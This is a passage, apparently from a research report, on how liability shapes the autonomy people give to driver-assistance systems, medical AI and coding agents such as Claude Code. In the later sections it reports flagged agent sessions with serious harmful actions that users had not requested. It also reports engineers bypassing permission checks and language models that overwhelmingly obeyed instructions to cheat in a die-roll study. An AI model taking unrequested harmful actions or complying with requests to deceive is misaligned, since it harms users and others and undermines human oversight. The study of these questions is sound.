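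According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the plaintiffs said the car should also have had geofencing to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Geofencing would have limited the car's autonomy and the camera would have enforced monitoring, so the jury in effect held the developer responsible for how much autonomy it let the user have.

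The Chamber, which supports Tesla, replies that none of the three was standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and more sensitive braking could make cars stop for hazards that don't exist. The Chamber also fears that carmakers will leave out useful features if adding one means they must add others.

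The point about the accelerator is strong against automatic braking but weaker against geofencing, because a driver who could not have switched Autopilot on might have hesitated before reaching for his phone. Other carmakers' practice is also an imperfect test of due care, since a precaution can be worth its cost before anyone adopts it. The fear about missing features is harder to dismiss. Suppliers did withdraw from the implant market when liability rose, although driver assistance matters far more to Tesla than implants did to those suppliers.

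In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). With that cut, Tesla would owe about $170 million, or 1.3 times the whole loss. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

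### The British approach to the person in the driving seat

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it is safe enough to need no human monitoring. Prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", with offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead, and can face fines or lose its authorisation.

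If the car signals her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving again once a set transition period ends. Even while she has immunity, she keeps duties unrelated to steering, such as insuring the car. For journeys that need nobody in charge, a licensed operator takes on the responsibilities.

The 2024 Act deals mainly with criminal law and regulation. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay victims when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. Victims don't have to prove a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it has to prove its own case, so the manufacturer may not have to pay for harm when nobody can show a fault. The residual rule proposed by Guerra and colleagues would make the manufacturer pay for that harm.

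The Act removes a duty that many people perform badly and keeps one that they can probably manage. Much depends on the length of the transition period. A longer one gives the user more time to look up and understand the road, but the car must be able to drive safely for that long after it meets something it can't handle. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so evidence on how users respond to it won't be available before then.

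### What models of car accidents add

Unlike most products, cars often collide with each other, and each may be both injurer and victim. If two driverless cars crash and each suffers $10,000 of damage, the crash costs $20,000 in total. But if each side compensates the other, each bears only $10,000. Both sides therefore have too little reason to make fewer trips or to invest in safety measures that courts can't judge.

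*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2020) proposes that each party to an accident pay damages to the state. If two cars collide and each owner loses $10,000, each would bear that loss and pay the state another $10,000, so each would face the full $20,000. This avoids the problem that no division of the loss between the two can make both choose the right activity level. Owners could insure themselves against their own losses. Victims would have little reason to report an accident, but two wrecked cars are hard to hide and driverless cars record a great deal.

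For many years, though, driverless cars will share the road with human drivers. In *Car Accidents in the Age of Robots*, De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021) model this mixed traffic. In their model, people buy a driverless car partly to avoid the effort of driving carefully and partly to pass liability to the manufacturer. They find that strict liability for both human drivers and manufacturers works better than negligence, because it leads to better research decisions and encourages people to switch to driverless cars. They also suggest that users of driverless cars pay something to a third party after an accident, so that they don't travel too much.

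*Smart products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2022) adds the question of when a company should launch. In an invented example, a human driver causes $1,000 of expected harm a year, and the first driverless model would cause $600. Two more years of work would cut that to $300. Buyers value the convenience enough to pay $500 a year more than the car costs to provide. If the manufacturer must pay for all the harm, it would lose $100 a year on each car it sold now, so it waits. During those two years, each person who would have bought the first model causes $800 more expected harm by driving herself.

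The delay happens because human drivers who take due care don't pay for the harm they still cause. If they did, switching would save them $1,000 a year, they would pay up to $1,500 a year for the driverless car, and the manufacturer could launch it immediately at a profit. Strict liability for only one side can therefore keep people using the more dangerous option. Halving the manufacturer's liability would also bring the launch forward, because the manufacturer would earn $200 a year on each car, but it would then have less reason to make the car safer after launch.

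### From cars to software agents

The heating-firm owner doesn't have to react as quickly as a driver, because her agent can hold an invoice until morning and she can telephone the supplier before she approves it. The takeover experiments therefore have little relevance to her, except where an agent acts without approval and she has to notice a mistake while it is happening. In that case, the agent might send dozens of payments in the 2.6 seconds that a driver takes to touch the wheel.

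The owner is also in less danger than a driver, who may die in a crash after looking away. She can approve a bad message about a boiler and be far from any fire it causes. If people let their attention slip when their own lives are at stake, she will probably let hers slip too. But liability can make more difference in her case, because she has fewer reasons of her own to be careful.

Most drivers must also carry insurance, which softens the effect of liability on them and usually lets someone hurt on the road recover at least part of the loss. No comparable requirement generally covers the use of software agents, so owners are more exposed and anyone harmed is less sure of being compensated.

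The way the Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the sensor seems most likely to carry over to AI agents. An agent's developer can record how long the owner keeps an invoice open before she approves it, and could suspend the agent's access to the bank if she approves too quickly. She might respond by reading more carefully, or she might just look at her phone for ten seconds with the invoice open before approving it.

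## What has medical decision support shown?

A doctor with an AI adviser is in much the same position as the heating-firm owner who approves her agent's emails. The software analyses a scan or a patient's record and makes a recommendation, which the doctor accepts or overrides. The doctor is the user, and the patient is the one harmed if the decision is wrong. Most legal experts still hold the doctor responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*.

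AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that malpractice payments in American radiology averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025. Doctors typically have insurance against such claims, but a lawsuit still takes up their time and hurts their reputation.

Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. An owner supervising an AI agent has no comparable professional custom to follow yet.

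### When the law blames the doctor

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works out what the standard of care means for a doctor who gets advice from an AI. The AI may recommend standard or nonstandard treatment, its advice may be right or wrong for the patient, and the doctor may follow or reject it. In four of the eight resulting cases, the patient gets the right treatment, so there is no injury to sue over.

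The table shows the four cases in which the patient is harmed. In the last column, the AI's advice itself becomes the standard of care, an alternative that Dai and Singh compare with existing law in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | Liable under the existing standard? | Liable if the AI's advice is the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
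| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes | No |

Under the existing standard, liability depends only on the treatment the doctor gives. Suppose the usual dose of an ovarian cancer drug is 15 mg per kilogram and the AI recommends 75. A doctor who gives 15 is safe from liability even if the AI was right and the patient gets worse, while a doctor who follows the AI and gives 75 is liable if the dose does harm.

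Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use medical AI was as a "confirmatory tool" (quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). Medical Economics (2025) reports that Gerke still gave that advice in October 2025. A doctor who follows it loses the AI's benefit in cases where it could have improved on ordinary practice.

The standard could change as more doctors use AI. Berz (2026) points out in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English courts will already question a doctor who did not use an available diagnostic test when there was a small risk of serious harm. But Berz argues that doctors should not be obliged to follow an AI just because it is more accurate on average. In Berz's view, a hospital or similar body should first have endorsed the system, and doctors should be able to understand its output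 well enough to judge it.

### Why a doctor might use AI for the wrong patients

Dai and Singh model a doctor who has to decide whether to consult the AI at all. From her own examination, she puts the chance that the standard treatment is right at α. The AI's recommendation is right with probability ρ. The right treatment gives the patient a benefit u, the wrong one does harm h, and using the AI costs the patient c, for example in lost privacy. A doctor who cared only about her patients would use the AI when

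(1 − ρ) + c/(u + h) ≤ α < ρ − c/(u + h)

Outside that range, she is already so sure of the answer that the AI's advice isn't worth its cost.

The doctor in the model also cares about her own income and liability. Dai and Singh assume that the AI's advice counts as evidence even under the existing standard, so a patient can sue a doctor over nonstandard treatment more easily if the AI advised against it, and less easily if the AI recommended it.

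An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose the right treatment is worth $10,000 more to the patient than the wrong one, c is $200, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the doctor gives her own money the same weight as her patient's welfare. If her nonstandard treatment does harm, she expects to pay $20,000 if she didn't use the AI, $30,000 if she rejected its advice and $10,000 if she followed it. If the AI's advice becomes the standard, she pays nothing for following it and $30,000 if she rejects it and harm results.

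| What guides the doctor | She uses the AI when the chance that standard treatment is right is |
|---|---|
| Only the patient's welfare | 22–78% |
| Welfare and liability, existing standard | 8–65% |
| Welfare and liability, AI's advice as the standard | 7–78% |

Under the existing standard, a doctor skips the AI when she puts the chance that the patient needs standard treatment between 65% and 78%, although using it would help the patient. Standard treatment protects her from liability, while the AI might recommend a nonstandard one that doesn't. When she puts the chance between 8% and 22%, she is fairly sure that the patient needs nonstandard treatment and would do better to trust her own judgement, but she uses the AI for legal cover. Making the AI's advice the standard removes the first problem and makes the second slightly worse. Dai and Singh find that neither standard is better for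 every patient.

Fees can distort her choices further. Suppose an insurer pays her $260 each time she uses the AI, and nonstandard treatment earns her an extra $4,000. Suppose also that the existing standard applies, but all damages are a tenth as large, to keep the fees in proportion. A doctor who is 95% sure that nonstandard treatment is right will give it whatever the AI recommends. If she is wrong, the AI will probably have disagreed with her, so using it raises her expected damages by $600 (0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $1,000). Since she has a 5% chance of being wrong, using the AI adds $30 to her expected damages overall. The fee exceeds the patient's cost by $60, which more than covers that $30, so she uses the AI and ignores its recommendation.

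When she is 80% sure, ignoring the AI would cost her $120, so she doesn't run it. She starts using it again only when she is less than 71% sure. Below that level she follows its advice, although she loses the $4,000 whenever it recommends standard treatment. The patient would already benefit from the AI when she is 78% sure. She therefore uses it in an easy case where it makes no difference and avoids it in some harder ones where it would help.

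The same arithmetic explains why doctors may use a more accurate AI less. If F is the fee and L is the amount by which the AI's disagreement raises her damages, she runs the AI and ignores it when α is below

(F − c) / [(2ρ − 1)L]

At 80% accuracy this is 60/600, or 10%. At 90% accuracy it falls to 60/800, or 7.5%, because a more accurate AI is more likely to contradict her when she is wrong. The result is less bad than it sounds, since she would have ignored the AI in every case that drops out. With these numbers, the more accurate AI also makes her start following its advice when she is 85% sure instead of 71%, so she uses it more overall.

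Dai and Singh suggest that insurers pay only when the doctor follows the AI's advice, which would reduce how often she uses the AI and then ignores it. It would also give her a financial reason to agree with the AI, which would weaken her as a check on its mistakes.

### How jurors judge doctors who had AI advice

Juries decide most American malpractice trials, and jurors may not reach the same conclusions as the liability table. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case, with a standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard one of 4,500 mg. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The analysis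 covered the 1,356 who passed the comprehension checks.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. Higher ratings mean that participants found the decision more reasonable:

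| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

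In 2020, having the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. The AI's advice would have made no difference if participants had applied the existing standard strictly. By 2023 the American figures had shrunk to 0.42 for the AI's support and 0.29 for the standard dose. The two surveys used different panels, so it isn't clear that opinion changed that much.

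A doctor whose AI recommends standard care therefore has a good legal reason to follow it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how any group rated accepting and rejecting the advice. Liability may thus discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice less than Price and colleagues feared. But the participants heard no expert witnesses and rated a decision instead of reaching a verdict. Every version also included an AI, so the ratings can't show whether having one makes a doctor more likely to lose a lawsuit.

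A study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 did include doctors without AI. As AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes it, 652 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
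| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the problem too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the problem, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with having no AI, jurors were 17 percentage points more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had found. When the AI agreed with her that there was no bleed, there was no statistically clear reduction in that likelihood. If every jury that sided with a patient awarded the average radiology payment, overriding a correct alarm would add about $57,000 to her expected damages. This estimate is rough because most cases settle before trial.

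Telling jurors about false alarms helped the radiologist a good deal in the brain bleed case and less in the cancer case. Lead author Michael Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect". The jurors' response makes sense, because overriding an alarm that is wrong half the time is less careless than overriding one that is nearly always right. That response also gives doctors an interest in having developers publish error rates, even when the rates are high.

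A March 2026 follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. All 282 mock jurors read that the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and that the radiologist had found nothing. In one version, she read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, she read it both before and after. When she read it once, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she read it twice.

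The second read did not help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. It may help real patients if it stops doctors from being swayed by the AI before they have looked for themselves. But hospitals would have a legal reason to require a second read even if it didn't help patients. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether it would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

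Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with AI. He expects patients to undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result.

### What doctors do with the advice

Liability can make doctors a useful check on AI only if they combine its advice well with their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists often don't. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses their data, describes one part of the experiment, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 chest X-rays: 15 with no help, 15 with the AI's predictions, 15 with the patient's clinical history and 15 with both.

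The clinical history improved radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not, on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present before anyone examines the image, and the radiologist and the AI each then put its probability at 80%. The combined probability is 94% if their evidence is independent, but still 80% if both estimates are based on the same faint shadow.

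Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The X-rays were old, so the radiologists did not have to worry about lawsuits from these patients, and something else must have led them to neglect the AI's advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI advice too little weight, in an experiment where the advice was a recommendation instead of a probability.

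Other doctors trusted AI too much in the two experiments of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, where an AI wrongly labeled some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them, although they could see that those patients recovered at the same rate as the others. This happened even when the treatment didn't work for anyone. Radiologists may resist AI advice because they know how to read the images themselves, while these physicians had no independent way to check the AI's label. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

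Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used hospital records to track nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 patient scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's alarms and 97% of its all-clear results. They rejected 30% of alarms at first, but only 12% by the second year.

The fall could mean that radiologists had learned when to trust the AI, that they had stopped checking it carefully or that they worried about disagreeing with it. Patient mortality did not change. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't found, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days were ones where both agreed there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but some clots may have cleared before the later scan.

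Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's alarms, while others accepted nearly all of them. They worked in the same hospital system and presumably under much the same liability rules, so those rules probably explain little of the difference.

### What doctors say about liability

*Radiologist burnout* reports that more than 52% of respondents to a survey of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI contributed to harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

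Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about what would happen in court if they disagreed with an AI's recommendation. One thought that a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be to blame if a patient died by suicide. Medical Economics (2025) reports that most of the 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups accepted that final responsibility was theirs. Surveys described in *From Assistance to Autonomy* found that the public mostly blames physicians for harm involving AI, while physicians more often blame developers and institutions.

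These answers don't show that worried doctors use AI less. The lung-clot records show doctors agreeing with the AI more over time, even though nobody had settled who would pay for its mistakes. The most direct test would be to change who is liable in some hospitals and not in others, and compare how often doctors use the AI and override it. No such study seems to exist.

### When the AI makes the diagnosis alone

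Some medical AI needs no doctor to interpret its results. IDx-DR, for example, screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a form of eye damage. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind it, and his colleagues argue that the developer should be liable for such software as long as the clinic used it properly. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* reports that they would hold the clinician liable when the clinician uses an AI only for assistance. Dai and Singh divide liability the same way.

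The division matches what each party can control. A clinic without an eye specialist can't tell whether the AI has misread a retina, so making the clinic pay for that mistake would not improve the diagnosis. The clinic can make sure the patient is suitable and the photographs are clear.

Developers still have a reason to sell assistive software. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Britain a system is cheaper and quicker to bring to market as clinical support than as a diagnostic tool. A medical developer can also keep a doctor in the process, and most of the liability with her, even if she adds little to the result. Carmakers face a similar choice when they decide whether to sell a system that the driver must supervise.

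If clinics care about liability, a developer's promise to accept it should lead more of them to use the software. There seems to be no evidence on whether it has. Growing use of IDx-DR wouldn't show that the promise was the reason, because insurers also pay clinics a fixed fee for each use, and clinics that use it don't need a specialist on site. A convincing study would offer the software at the same price to all clinics, but include the promise for only some of them.

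### Whether doctors pay for errors they can't control

Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing the legal consequences of errors they had little power to prevent. In one of their examples, an AI recommends starting a diabetes patient on insulin. The doctor may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups. She can accept the recommendation or override it, but she has no say in how the system reached it.

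Lawton and colleagues argue that the doctor is also the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the developer has to find and prove a defect in complicated software, and under the British product liability law they describe, software supplied without hardware may not count as a product. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the patient can expect to collect the money because the hospital is usually liable for her negligence too. The doctor could ask the developer to contribute, but she would have the same difficulty proving a defect, and the developer's contract may rule out such a claim. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to respond by turning the AI off.

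The usual reply is that somebody has to make the final check, and only the doctor has met the patient. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, because radiologists performed better when they knew the patient's clinical history. Berz adds that a doctor is not negligent if her choice was reasonable for a human being in her position. Berz would also let courts draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose evidence it controlled, which could make secrecy less useful as a defence for developers and hospitals.

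In principle, then, a careful doctor should bear little liability for an AI's hidden faults. But the mock jurors blamed a radiologist more for missing the same bleed when an AI had found it. Doctors may face less risk where medical experts have more influence over the outcome. The German physicians rated the doctor's decisions 0.67 points higher than American adults did, across all four versions of the cancer case.

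Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal for doctors and developers to share the risk through an insurance pool. They also suggest that the AI could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, rather than recommend a treatment such as insulin. The doctor and patient could then decide together. The doctor would still be liable, but she would have made more of the decision herself.

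How much liability a clinician should bear depends on which errors she can catch. Holding her responsible for ignoring a patient's allergy gives her a reason to ask about allergies. But if she can't spot a flaw in the AI's training data, holding her responsible for it can only lead her to use the AI less or order extra tests.

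## How much autonomy do users grant AI agents today, and why?

A single setting often lets users of an AI agent change how much it does on its own, whereas drivers and doctors mostly have to use an automated system as it comes. Developers can record which setting users choose. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic and cover Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for the user's permission before acting.

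### What the usage records show

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved all of its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.)

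Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in. That is plausible, although many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

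The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, so the figures don't show that a typical user doubles the autonomy she grants.

The agent's longest turns also grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January, then fell somewhat. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model would finish the same work sooner.

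Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. These numbers are approximate because an AI model classified the decisions and the users' expertise from transcripts.

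For the heating firm, choosing which invoices to pay is a decision about what to do, and finding the supplier's account is a decision about how to do it. Even if the owner makes every decision about what to do, the agent could still pay the wrong company.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers run on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, a category that includes emailing a customer and would include the message about the boiler. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would still take about eight irreversible ones.

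The 73% is probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. But people may review some of the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where users can often test an agent's work before releasing it, while the heating-firm owner can't test a payment in the same way.

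### Why people stop approving each step

Liability rules changed little over these months and were the same for new and experienced users, so they can't explain why experienced users use automatic approval more. But the figures don't rule out an effect of liability, since users might have granted far more autonomy if someone else had to pay for every mistake.

One likely cause is that the agents improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A user who sees fewer mistakes has less reason to check for them, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model. But the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model release, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed.

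Another reason is that people tire of approving things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, someone who reads them all and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Users may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different one.

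An experiment in the same post is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Default settings also affect how much autonomy users grant. New users of Claude Code began with manual approval, so some of the later rise may come from people switching off a feature they never wanted. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate AI check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Usage figures from after these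 changes will partly reflect Anthropic's choice of default, so they will be weaker evidence of what users want.

### When the developer's check replaces the user's

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers caught six of the 116 it allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. In the bilateral model's terms, the developer's precaution stopped most of the dangerous commands, and the user's stopped very few of the rest. If those figures held generally, a court that treated approving every action as due care would lead users to spend a lot of time for very little extra safety.

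But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad approval. The 13.6% therefore measures monitoring without liability, and someone who expected to pay for a deleted database might have read more carefully. The commands were also recognisably dangerous, whereas a payment to a company with a name similar to a supplier's looks routine. An automatic check might miss that payment, but an owner who knows her suppliers would notice it.

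Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences between their tasks could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

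The new default shifts much of the checking from the user to the developer. But Anthropic's consumer terms still make users responsible for the agent's actions, so Anthropic has less at stake when its check fails than if it had promised to pay for any resulting harm.

### What companies let their agents do

Liability should influence a large company more than a sole trader, because the company has more assets to lose and lawyers to warn it. In August, Anthropic left auto mode off by default for its Enterprise plan to give administrators time to review the change. Administrators can also set one default for the whole company or disable auto mode. A cautious legal department could use these controls to limit what employees' agents do, but their existence doesn't show that legal departments do so.

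The companies that Anthropic names as adopters give other reasons. Gusto switched to auto mode because its engineers were responding to constant permission requests by bypassing the checks entirely. For those engineers, auto mode may have reduced the agent's autonomy. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees to standardise how they develop software. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the feature, so they provide little evidence about companies that declined it.

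There seems to be no published evidence from 2026 that legal exposure has led companies to restrict their agents' permissions. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of the terms for AI coding tools, lists closely related questions for future research: whether contractual disclaimers make people use the tools more cautiously, and whether organisations change how they review and release software when they adopt agents.

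Insurance renewals could help test whether liability affects how much autonomy companies grant AI agents. Companies renew their policies at different times of year, so researchers could compare agents' permissions just before and after a company's insurer adds an AI exclusion. They would need the companies' permission settings, which neither insurers nor developers normally publish.

### What people say they would allow

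Most people have rarely handed tasks to an agent. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's competition regulator, notes that most consumer AI has so far left users to monitor and act for themselves. Survey answers are therefore largely guesses about a product respondents haven't used.

People say they would be cautious when the stakes are high. The polling company YouGov found that 65% of Americans definitely would not let AI fly a passenger plane they were on without human review or oversight. Answers about shopping depend heavily on who asks and how. In a survey by the payments company Visa, reported by Chain Store Age, six in ten consumers said they would not let AI spend any amount without approval. A survey by the marketing agency Croud, reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), found that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without approving that particular purchase. The two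 results can't both be true of the same group of people, and both companies have a commercial interest in AI shopping.

Blackbox's *The Delegation Contract* surveyed 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, commissioned the survey. Of the respondents, 77% preferred to approve an agent's actions beforehand, and only about one in ten were fully comfortable with an agent acting on its own, including on financial decisions.

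Blackbox also asked what people would do after a costly mistake, such as a non-refundable hotel booking for the wrong date. In response, 55% said they would keep using the agent but only for non-financial tasks, 31% would keep using it for everything and treat the mistake as their own, and 14% would stop using it. If people reacted to liability in the same way, many would delegate fewer kinds of task. The question didn't offer closer monitoring as an answer, so the results don't show how many would choose that instead.

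People also disagree about who should pay. When Blackbox asked who should be responsible for an agent's financial mistake, 38% said all parties should share responsibility, 28% named the company that built the AI, 20% the user and 14% the platform where the transaction took place. In a YouGov survey, Americans likely to use shopping agents most often named the AI company, but there was no consensus. In a British survey reported by SecurityBrief UK, 54% thought the company behind a shopping agent should be accountable for refunds.

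These beliefs could weaken the effect of liability on users. A user who assumes that the AI company will pay has no financial reason to check the agent's work, even if the company's terms make her responsible. She may not learn the real rule until after an accident, when she has already granted the agent its autonomy.

A jury may also blame the user for what the agent did. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 36% of the 199 mock jurors at first assigned some fault to the AI itself. When they had to divide the blame again without the AI, some of its share moved to the user or the victim, rather than all of it going to the company that deployed the AI, in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

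### Delegating to avoid blame

In the economic models, people delegate to save effort or get better results. Experiments suggest that they sometimes also delegate to feel or appear less responsible.

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Instead of choosing themselves, some participants could delegate to an AI and others to another person. In the larger of two studies, with samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the person.

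When the donation was real instead of hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to a person fell. People who could delegate to the AI also rated its competence slightly higher when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-justification. If they are right, people over-trust AI partly because they want to hand over an uncomfortable decision, and publishing error rates may not be enough to correct this. But delegating could relieve the participants only of a feeling of responsibility, whereas a strictly liable user still has to pay for harm the agent causes.

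Delegating a task to a machine can also reduce how much other people blame the person who delegated it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports an experiment with 149 people at a German university, in which participants judged others who could delegate a task. According to Irlenbusch's summary in *Human Trust in AI* (2026), participants were more lenient after a bad outcome if a machine had failed, but showed no comparable leniency if the delegate was human.

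*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way people instruct a machine affects how honest they are. Participants privately observed ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they told a machine exactly what to report for each roll. Only about 15% were honest when they instead set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it.

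Written instructions, which are closer to how people use agents now, had a smaller effect. Participants reported that about a quarter of these requests asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between requests to machines and to people. But GPT-4 and three other language models overwhelmingly obeyed instructions to cheat fully, while about half of the human agents refused. Today's models may behave differently, and Köbis and colleagues found that explicit prohibitions could reduce the cheating.

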